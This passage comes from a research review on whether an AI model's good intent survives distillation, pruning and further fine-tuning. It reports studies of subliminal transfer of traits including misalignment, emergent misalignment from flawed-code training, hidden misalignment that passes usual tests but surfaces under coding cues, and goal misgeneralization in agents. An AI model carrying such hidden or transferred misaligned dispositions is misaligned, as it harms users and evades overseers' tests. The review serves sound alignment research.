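A toy model shows why *δ* would point that way. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. Its answers about numbers depend on their sum, and its preference for owls equals the first weight. Raising the first weight to 1.2 produces a teacher whose weights sum to 2.2. A student that starts with both weights at 1 is then trained only to match that sum. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 1.1, so the student acquires half of the teacher's extra preference for owls from data that contain no owls. If the student started from a different model, its preference for owls might depend on some other weight that training on sums would not change.

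In real models, the trait appears to pass from teacher to student as a single direction in the model's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. Training on numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in the student, more than half of its new preference disappeared. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to a model didn't make it prefer the animal, and students didn't pick up these preferences either.

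Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions given with the test. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of replies when the test used the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it used none. The original rate was 8.9 per cent.

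In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They found that teacher and student don't have to share an origin, although it helps a great deal. With lists of numbers, 97 per cent of students that started from the same model as their teacher ended with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, typically 35 percentage points above their own control. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, only 19 per cent passed that test, and the typical gap was 0.8 points. In the Pythia models, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. Made-up lists with the same frequencies passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference.

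Sharing an origin mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had removed references to the animal from the text. The probabilities carried part of the information, since a teacher with a preference for bears gives words related to bears a higher probability even where the text isn't about bears. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, much less of the preference passed. Their smallest model passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from them, although most compression goes from large models to small ones.

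The two ways of learning also need very different amounts of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. With full probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90 per cent of the effect from a few hundred texts, each used several times.

Nearly all these experiments concern harmless tastes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a trait is good or bad. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), two other groups have passed misaligned behaviour from teacher to student in this way. A developer who removes every harmful example from a misaligned teacher's output may therefore still pass on some of its misalignment. In principle, a well-meaning teacher could also pass on good intent through algebra problems, where the simplicity argument implied that almost none of it would show.

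This fits the idea that a disposition can be compact enough to survive where knowledge doesn't. A preference that amounts to one vector can pass through lists of numbers, but nobody would expect knowledge of Korean to. This kind of transfer is most likely to matter when a developer makes a student by pruning its teacher and then retrains it on the teacher's outputs, because the two then share an origin. A student that starts from random weights, like Lee and colleagues', is less exposed. Even in favourable conditions the effect is erratic, so developers couldn't rely on it to preserve good intent.

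### A physical model of repeated distillation

Christiano's plan requires many rounds of distillation, and few experiments go beyond one. *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to predict what would happen over more rounds. It treats every request as harmless or harmful and every reply as an answer or a refusal. Reliability is the probability that a model answers a harmless request, and safety is the probability that it refuses a harmful one.

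In Yi and colleagues' model, the log-odds of reliability and safety add up to a constant that reflects how well the system distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For 95 per cent reliability and 80 per cent safety, the sum is 4.33. If the system answered more requests of every kind, raising reliability to 99 per cent, safety would fall to 43 per cent. They compared this relationship with results from two earlier experiments that varied how readily an AI model refused, and the results lay roughly along the predicted curves.

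Yi and colleagues add to their account of distillation a single number for how strongly a student follows its teacher. They assume that each new student is smaller and starts without some fraction of its teacher's tendencies. They predict that if this fraction is above a critical value, which is 42 per cent when the strength is 0.9, repeated distillation drives both reliability and safety to 50 per cent, so the last student answers or refuses at random. Below the critical value, the tendencies should settle at stable levels. They leave these predictions for others to test.

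Even if the predictions proved correct, they wouldn't show whether intent outlasts competence, because the same equation describes how both reliability and safety decay. In addition, reliability measures only whether the model answers, so a student that answered every harmless question wrongly would have a perfect reliability score.

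## Experiments with further training: whether good and bad dispositions hold

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, to suit a particular job. Engineers usually also fine-tune a model after pruning it, to recover its skills, so further training often follows compression. It is also the closest thing to a test of Christiano's basin of attraction. If a basin exists, a model with nearly the right aims should return to them after a small push, or at least stay close.

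### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code as material for a security course. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. The apparent intentions of whoever wrote the examples seem to matter too.

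The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suggest that selecting the questions inflated the higher figure.

Counting refusals can miss emergent misalignment, in which a model begins to answer innocent questions harmfully. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a standard jailbreak test to models that had changed in this way, and the test showed no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment is arguably closer to a change of intent than a lost refusal is, because the model produces harmful answers that nobody asked for.

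Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced clearer cases by training models, some as small as half a billion weights, on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that 40 per cent of the answers from a model with 14 billion weights became misaligned, while 99 per cent stayed coherent. The model's disposition had changed, though it could still write sensible replies.

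Turner, Soligo and colleagues caused the effect by training a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. The adapter consists of one list of numbers for the matrix's rows and one for its columns, and their product is added to the matrix. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to control for the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent in every model and domain it tested. The choice of training data may explain part of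 the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that flawed code caused less misalignment than bad advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results also give some evidence that a good disposition resists further training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing flawed code after about 1,000 examples, with no significant loss of alignment compared with its control. Its alignment then fell sharply. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the skill by the last checkpoint before it appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that alignment degraded last, after the model's style and persona had changed.

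### Why the general disposition is easier to learn

A model can fit examples of bad financial advice in two ways. It can learn to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise, or it can learn to give harmful answers about everything. The examples don't distinguish between these because they only cover money. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) managed to train the narrow disposition, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the chosen subject. They then compared the narrow and general dispositions by their efficiency and stability. The general one was much easier to achieve, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

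Efficiency is how much a weight change of a given size lowers the loss on the training examples, and stability is how little that loss rises when someone then disturbs the changed weights.

A simple calculation shows why efficiency matters. Suppose a model will give bad advice if training shifts one of its internal scores by 1. The shift equals the change in a weight times the activation of the feature it multiplies. On the training examples, a general feature such as "this answer should do harm" has an activation of 1, and a feature specific to harmful answers about money has an activation of 0.5. The general solution needs a weight change of 1, and the narrow solution 2. Gradient descent also changes each weight in proportion to its feature's activation, so each step shifts the score four times as much through the general feature. The model will mostly learn the general solution, even though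 nothing in the data rewards harmful answers on other subjects.

An experimenter could compare the solutions' stability by adding random noise a tenth as large as each weight change and checking which solution then fits the examples better. If the general solution does, rounding errors or a little unrelated training should damage it less.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution that training might reach without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. Some schedules repeatedly enlarged the steps, which can move a model from one minimum to another. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but was better aligned on other subjects. Apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more questions, and they found no meaningful alternative.

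The general disposition may be easy to learn because the model already contains it. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's activations into millions of features and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned copies. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, without any bad answers for the model to imitate. They concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that bad fine-tuning weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the identity of an assistant. This fits Lu and colleagues' account, in which a model can drift from its usual character.

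Nadaf tested this explanation in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any bad training, he identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Three attempts to remove the bad disposition after fine-tuning by editing the weights failed.

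*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. Some researchers attribute it to a latent character, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process itself. On any of these accounts, the results support the idea that a disposition can be compact and easy for a small student to acquire. They don't show that this is especially true of good dispositions, because the disposition here is a bad one.

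### Behaviour learned from little data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning damages alignment more than it damages what a model learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a method of file compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

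They imagine one model compressing a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new dataset together. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and let *l* be the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, their theorem is

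dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the weaker spring stretches further.

Simple counting gives much the same result. Suppose a model has seen 10,000 examples of one behaviour and 100 of another, and predicts each at the frequency it has seen. Ten contrary examples reduce the probability of the first behaviour from 1 to 10,000/10,010, which lowers its log-probability by 0.0014 bits. For the second behaviour, ten contrary examples reduce the probability to 100/110, which lowers its log-probability by 0.14 bits, about 95 times as much.

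This explains why competence might outlast aligned intent, since pretraining teaches most of a model's knowledge and a much smaller amount of later training teaches it to behave well. But the explanation depends on the amount of training rather than on intent itself, so a skill learned from a few thousand examples should also be easy to undo, and so should emergent misalignment. The theorem also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model without showing it the earlier data again.

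In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a Llama model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, with differences from 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as evidence that models tend to keep their original behaviour, although the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

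For the second test, the researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to morality.

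Larger models reverted faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial fall was steepest in the largest. It also grew steeper as a small Llama-style model's pretraining data increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found more emergent misalignment in larger models, and models that began better aligned fell further. Earlier experiments showed that larger models tolerate more random damage, so their dispositions seem to withstand noise better but change more easily with further training. A small student may be easier to damage by rounding but slower to pick up a new disposition from bad examples.

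### Good behaviour taught during pretraining

If alignment fails because models learn it late and from little data, developers could teach it earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well. They then gave the models scenarios and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

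The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with them. The documents described situations similar to those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on a separate set of questions with no matching documents. Documents about badly behaved AI had less effect, raising the rate on the first set of questions from 45 to 51 per cent and leaving it at 40 per cent on the second.

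Every model then went through the same further training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had read about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one without added documents. The harm from reading about badly behaved AI did not last, and that model ended up less misaligned than the one without added documents, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that later training discouraged.

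The amount of data mattered less than Ji and colleagues' argument might suggest. Adding the good documents throughout pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 13.2 per cent after further training with no special instructions. Adding less than a tenth as much data at the end of pretraining led to a rate of 15.2 per cent. The good documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

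These results concern which of two described actions a model picks, and a model might act differently when it has to carry out a task. The effect of the better start lasted through training on millions of ordinary conversations, but Tice and colleagues found that it didn't protect models from emergent misalignment when they were trained on a narrow set of bad examples.

Developers can also shape a model's character after pretraining. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to adopt 11 characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They wrote principles for each character and trained the models partly on text in which the models reflected on themselves. The training changed the models' character with little or no effect on general abilities. Because the same method could produce kindness or malevolence, its success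 is evidence that character is easy to change, but only weak evidence that a good character lasts.

### How much data restores a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training the misaligned model on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

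The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) used even less data. It repaired models that had learned from 100 to 1,000 harmful examples by training them on one example of a safe answer, although the researchers chose that example from 10,000 candidates. A little narrow good training can also have broad effects in a model that never had safety training. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about one type of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer across a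 general test, including on types of harm that they had filtered out of the training data.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to distrust some of the smallest figures. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples seemed enough to realign it, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

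Training on more good data doesn't necessarily remove a bad disposition either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when a question contained cues related to code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. Mixing the good and bad data had a similar result. When 20 per cent of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent of the same questions when the coding format was added.

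| Starting model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned GPT-4o (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 pieces of flawed code | 6 to 20% misaligned answers |
| Misaligned GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | About 120 pieces of secure code | 0.1% misaligned answers |
| Misaligned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (Dubiński and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 good conversations | Aligned on usual tests, misaligned with coding cues |
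| Model without safety training (Del Pinal and colleagues) | 500 helpful and 500 narrow safety examples | Safer on a general test |
| Small models trained to be safe (Ji and colleagues) | 100 to 2,000 unsafe conversations | Rapid loss of safety, then a slower decline |

Comparing 6,000 bad examples with 120 good ones doesn't show that good behaviour is fifty times easier to teach, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the smallest number that would have worked. In Schreiber and Goldstein's seven cases, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after about 1,000 to 4,600 examples. They updated the weights once for every 128 examples, which makes 8 to 36 updates. Wang and colleagues updated them once for every four examples and needed about 35 updates. Good and bad behaviour therefore seem to take a similar number of updates to teach, although the models and the sizes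 of the steps differed.

Direct training for compliance also takes few examples, at most 400 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o had already been trained extensively in good behaviour before anyone misaligned it, so the 120 examples probably restored a disposition that was still largely present. Similarly, the good conversations in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment seem to have masked a bad disposition that was still present.

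### One basin, two or none

Christiano's basin of attraction exists only if a nearly corrigible model helps correct its own errors. In most of these experiments, the researchers train a model toward bad behaviour with bad examples, then correct it themselves with good ones. This shows that training can easily produce either disposition, but not that a model would move toward either on its own.

Training on harmless data is a better test, because it changes a model without targeting good or bad behaviour. The results are mixed. Tice and colleagues report that the good effects of their pretraining persisted when harmless further training changed the models' abilities, but Budathoki and colleagues found that training on harmless examples weakened refusals.

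Wang and colleagues describe a case closer to the one in the basin argument, because the model was already slightly misaligned. This version of GPT-4o, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, scored 7 per cent on their misalignment test because of faults in a few areas, such as dangerous advice to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made these faults worse. In the recursion for repeated training, that would correspond to an *r* above 1, where existing error grows. Wang and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the model had no opportunity to notice the faults or report them to an overseer.

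There is better evidence that each disposition is somewhat robust once a model has it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, the good disposition held through roughly the first thousand pieces of flawed code. Nadaf found that a behavioural loss rose about seven times as steeply when an aligned model's weights moved toward the reckless character as when they moved in random directions, so the model could not drift freely toward that character. The bad disposition survived Nadaf's edits to the weights. It also survived training on thousands of good conversations, after which it still appeared in response to coding cues.

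I would therefore count two basins if a basin is just a region where a disposition withstands small disturbances, but none so far in Christiano's sense. Ji and colleagues' models moved back toward what they had learned in pretraining, which might suggest a single basin there, but their training pushed them that way.

In a direct test, a slightly misaligned model would help prepare its own next round of training, for instance by choosing the examples. If its errors shrank over several rounds, and by more than with randomly chosen examples, that would be evidence of attraction toward good dispositions. Until someone shows this, an engineer who retrains a pruned model on ordinary text has little reason to expect its good intent to recover along with its skills.

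## Measurements of failure: incompetence or the wrong goal

Suppose two assistants each book 100 flights and get 20 wrong. One mixes up dates and airports at random. The other books well unless its favourite airline flies the route, in which case it always picks that airline, even when the times don't suit the traveller. Only the first assistant would benefit from repeating its work. If it made each booking three times, with independent mistakes, and kept the majority choice, its error rate would fall from 20 per cent to about 10. The second would make the same 20 bad bookings every time, and more skill would only make it better at booking its favourite airline.

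If intent survives compression better than competence, a compressed model should fail mostly through muddled attempts to help. If intent is lost first, the model should remain capable but consistently pursue a different goal. An error rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. Researchers have developed measurements that partly do, but they have hardly used them on compressed models.

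### Skilled agents with the wrong target

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new situation but pursued the wrong goal. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to find the coin or the wall.

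Other agents made similar mistakes. One that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another earned rewards only for opening chests, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes like these when they are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they are simpler. This is a problem for the simplicity argument, because a student with little capacity may well learn a simple aim, but the simplest aim that fits its teacher's outputs could be the equivalent of moving right. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A teacher's outputs might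 likewise need only a few examples that distinguish its aim from simpler ones, provided the developer knows which examples those are.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. They then paired it with a partner that used a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. An agent that moved at random or did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

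In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so nothing in its experience distinguished sustainable chopping from chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilful, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and it took a long time to learn restraint. The agent's lack of skill had hidden the fault in its goal, and a compressed model could look better intentioned than its teacher for the same reason.

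These agents had never learned the intended goal, so they could not have lost it through damage. But the experiments show that skill can carry over to new situations when the goal doesn't, which is the opposite of what the claim about compression predicts.

Langosco and colleagues also devised a way to tell the two failures apart. In a small grid, they calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, and how probable if it were following fixed habits with no goal. Starting from equal odds, an agent that went to the wrong square had a 99.99 per cent chance of being goal-directed, compared with 7 per cent for one that got lost. The researchers concede that the method quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, and it requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which nobody could write for a language model.

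### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a simpler measure that works on language models. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error across all questions that comes from variance. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed, so the variation came from randomness in how it generates text and, on some tests, from changing the sample questions in its prompt.

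Suppose a question has options A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the correct answer, so choosing B gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2. A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0), a bias² of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

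A model that guesses evenly among three options has an average answer of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so its bias² is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. It is wrong two thirds of the time, and each wrong answer has an error of 2, so its average error is 4/3. The remaining 2/3 is variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore only 0.5, although its answers are as random as they could be. The error-incoherence is the same with any number of options.

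| Behaviour on the question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Even guessing | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise B or C equally | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.93 |

The bottom two rows show a weakness in the measure. A model that always makes the same mistake when it goes wrong scores almost as high as one whose mistakes are scattered. If a model is right with probability *p* and otherwise always picks B, its bias² is 2(1 − *p*)² and its error is 2(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. If B were the harmful option, a model that chose it one time in ten and never chose C would score 0.9, even though all its mistakes would be harmful.

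A score near 1 therefore means the model's average answer is nearly right. A score near 0 means the model repeats its mistakes, which could reflect a wrong goal, a false belief or a fault. A badly damaged model that answers "B" to everything would score 0 without pursuing any goal. The measure does separate the two booking assistants. The one with a favourite airline scores 0. If the muddled one has a 20 per cent chance of getting each booking wrong, it scores between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on how many wrong flights it might choose.

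For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related measure based on the logarithms of a model's probabilities. They report that squared error gave qualitatively similar results.

### Errors over long chains of reasoning

The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and software problems from SWE-bench, where a model edits code and unit tests check the result. Other questions covered the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

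In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers compared the longer half of a model's attempts at each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were considerably less coherent. One critic of the study objected that this still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A question may have only one or two options that a short argument can plausibly support, while a long argument can support any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model.

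Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question. In theory, averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, and their results matched this. For the model in the table that is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks B, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the total error from 0.2 to 0.04, half of which would be bias.

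This matters for Christiano's plan because amplification combines many copies of a model. Combining copies can average out much of the damage if distillation makes a student's answers more scattered, but it doesn't help if distillation shifts the student's average answer, because every copy shares the shift. Averaging is also difficult when a model acts in the world, where it often can't undo an action and try again.

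Von Rad and colleagues found that pruned models lose more of their reasoning than of their knowledge, so compression probably does the most harm on long tasks. Uncompressed models' errors are also most scattered on those tasks. If the extra errors of compressed models were scattered too, that would be some evidence that intent survives compression better than competence, but Hägele and colleagues didn't test this.

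### From large models to small ones

They did compare models of different sizes to see how failures change as models grow. The results can also serve as a rough guide to what happens when models shrink.

For the Qwen3 models, MMLU questions were grouped by difficulty, measured by how long the 32-billion-weight version reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence, meaning their mistakes were less scattered. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence varied more with reasoning length than with model size. At a given length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on the science questions, even though the larger ones answered more of them correctly.

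The smaller models in the Qwen3 comparison were distilled from larger ones. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used the 32-billion and 235-billion-weight models to teach the versions with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. These students learned partly from text that a teacher had generated, and partly from the teacher's guidance on text that they had generated themselves. The comparison therefore covers distilled students of different sizes, with one of their teachers as the largest model. If the small models had each been trained independently, it would reveal little about distillation.

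The result on easy questions matches the claim's prediction, since the smaller students' extra mistakes look more like lapses than a consistent pull toward a wrong answer. But distillation covered only the last stage of training. Before that, every Qwen3 model learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text, so much of a student's knowledge, and perhaps some of its character, didn't come from the teacher. The 32-billion-weight model also went through a different final stage from the others, so comparing it with them mixes the effects of size and training method. The questions also tested knowledge, so a student that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than a bad goal.

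Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues is closer to a distillation with a known aim. The teacher was in effect a simple program they wrote to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions by taking small steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million weights. Each then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

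Larger networks had much less bias than smaller ones, but variance fell more slowly with size. The smallest networks followed the correct path for a while and then stalled. So errors were more systematic in smaller networks, which is the reverse of the pattern on easy questions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. This seems to support the claim, since it suggests that the aim takes less capacity than the skill. It also means that bias grows faster than variance as a student gets smaller. Both can be true. If, hypothetically, each doubling in size divided bias² by 4 and variance by 2, each halving would multiply bias² by 4 and variance by only 2.

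| Relative size | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.20 |

Halving the largest model adds 0.25 to variance and 0.19 to bias², so most of the new error is variance. Halving the model of size 2 adds 2 to variance and 12 to bias². If real models behaved like this, mild compression would mostly make them unreliable, and severe compression would mostly make them consistently wrong. Whether the intent to help survived better than competence would then depend on how far the developer had compressed the model.

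The answer would also depend on whether bias in this task is related to the network's aims. A network that stalls short of the lowest point may be unable to work out the next step, which is a failure of competence. An experimenter could test this by moving a stalled network away from where it stopped. If it returned to the same place from every direction, it would be behaving as though that place were its target. If it stalled somewhere new each time, there would be little reason to think it had the wrong target.

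The pattern by size isn't firmly established either. When Hägele and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. In their summary of the work, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

### Objections to the measure

The most detailed criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), first objects to the study's use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent undermines itself or can't keep to a purpose. By the study's definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken model that gives one answer to everything. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias is highly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. The critique questions whether a high incoherence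 score is reassuring, since a superhuman system could have one because its few errors were scattered, and still be very good at achieving its goals.

A commenter added that varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and a novelist may want a different suggestion each time. If an experimenter defined a single correct answer for such tasks, the measure would count skilful variation as noise.

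A reply on the study's behalf accepted much of this. It conceded that the term had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the subject. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

Another objection in the critique is that bias due to lack of ability differs from bias due to a bad disposition. The small networks in the bowl experiment had a lot of bias, but nobody would call them ill-intentioned.

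In reply to the critique, David Johnston defended the connection between variance and aims. He argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, as the agent in CoinRun did, so its failures would be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. He was unsure whether the bowl experiment was a great test of whether the right target or general skill comes first, and he thought a well-calibrated summary would call the study extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

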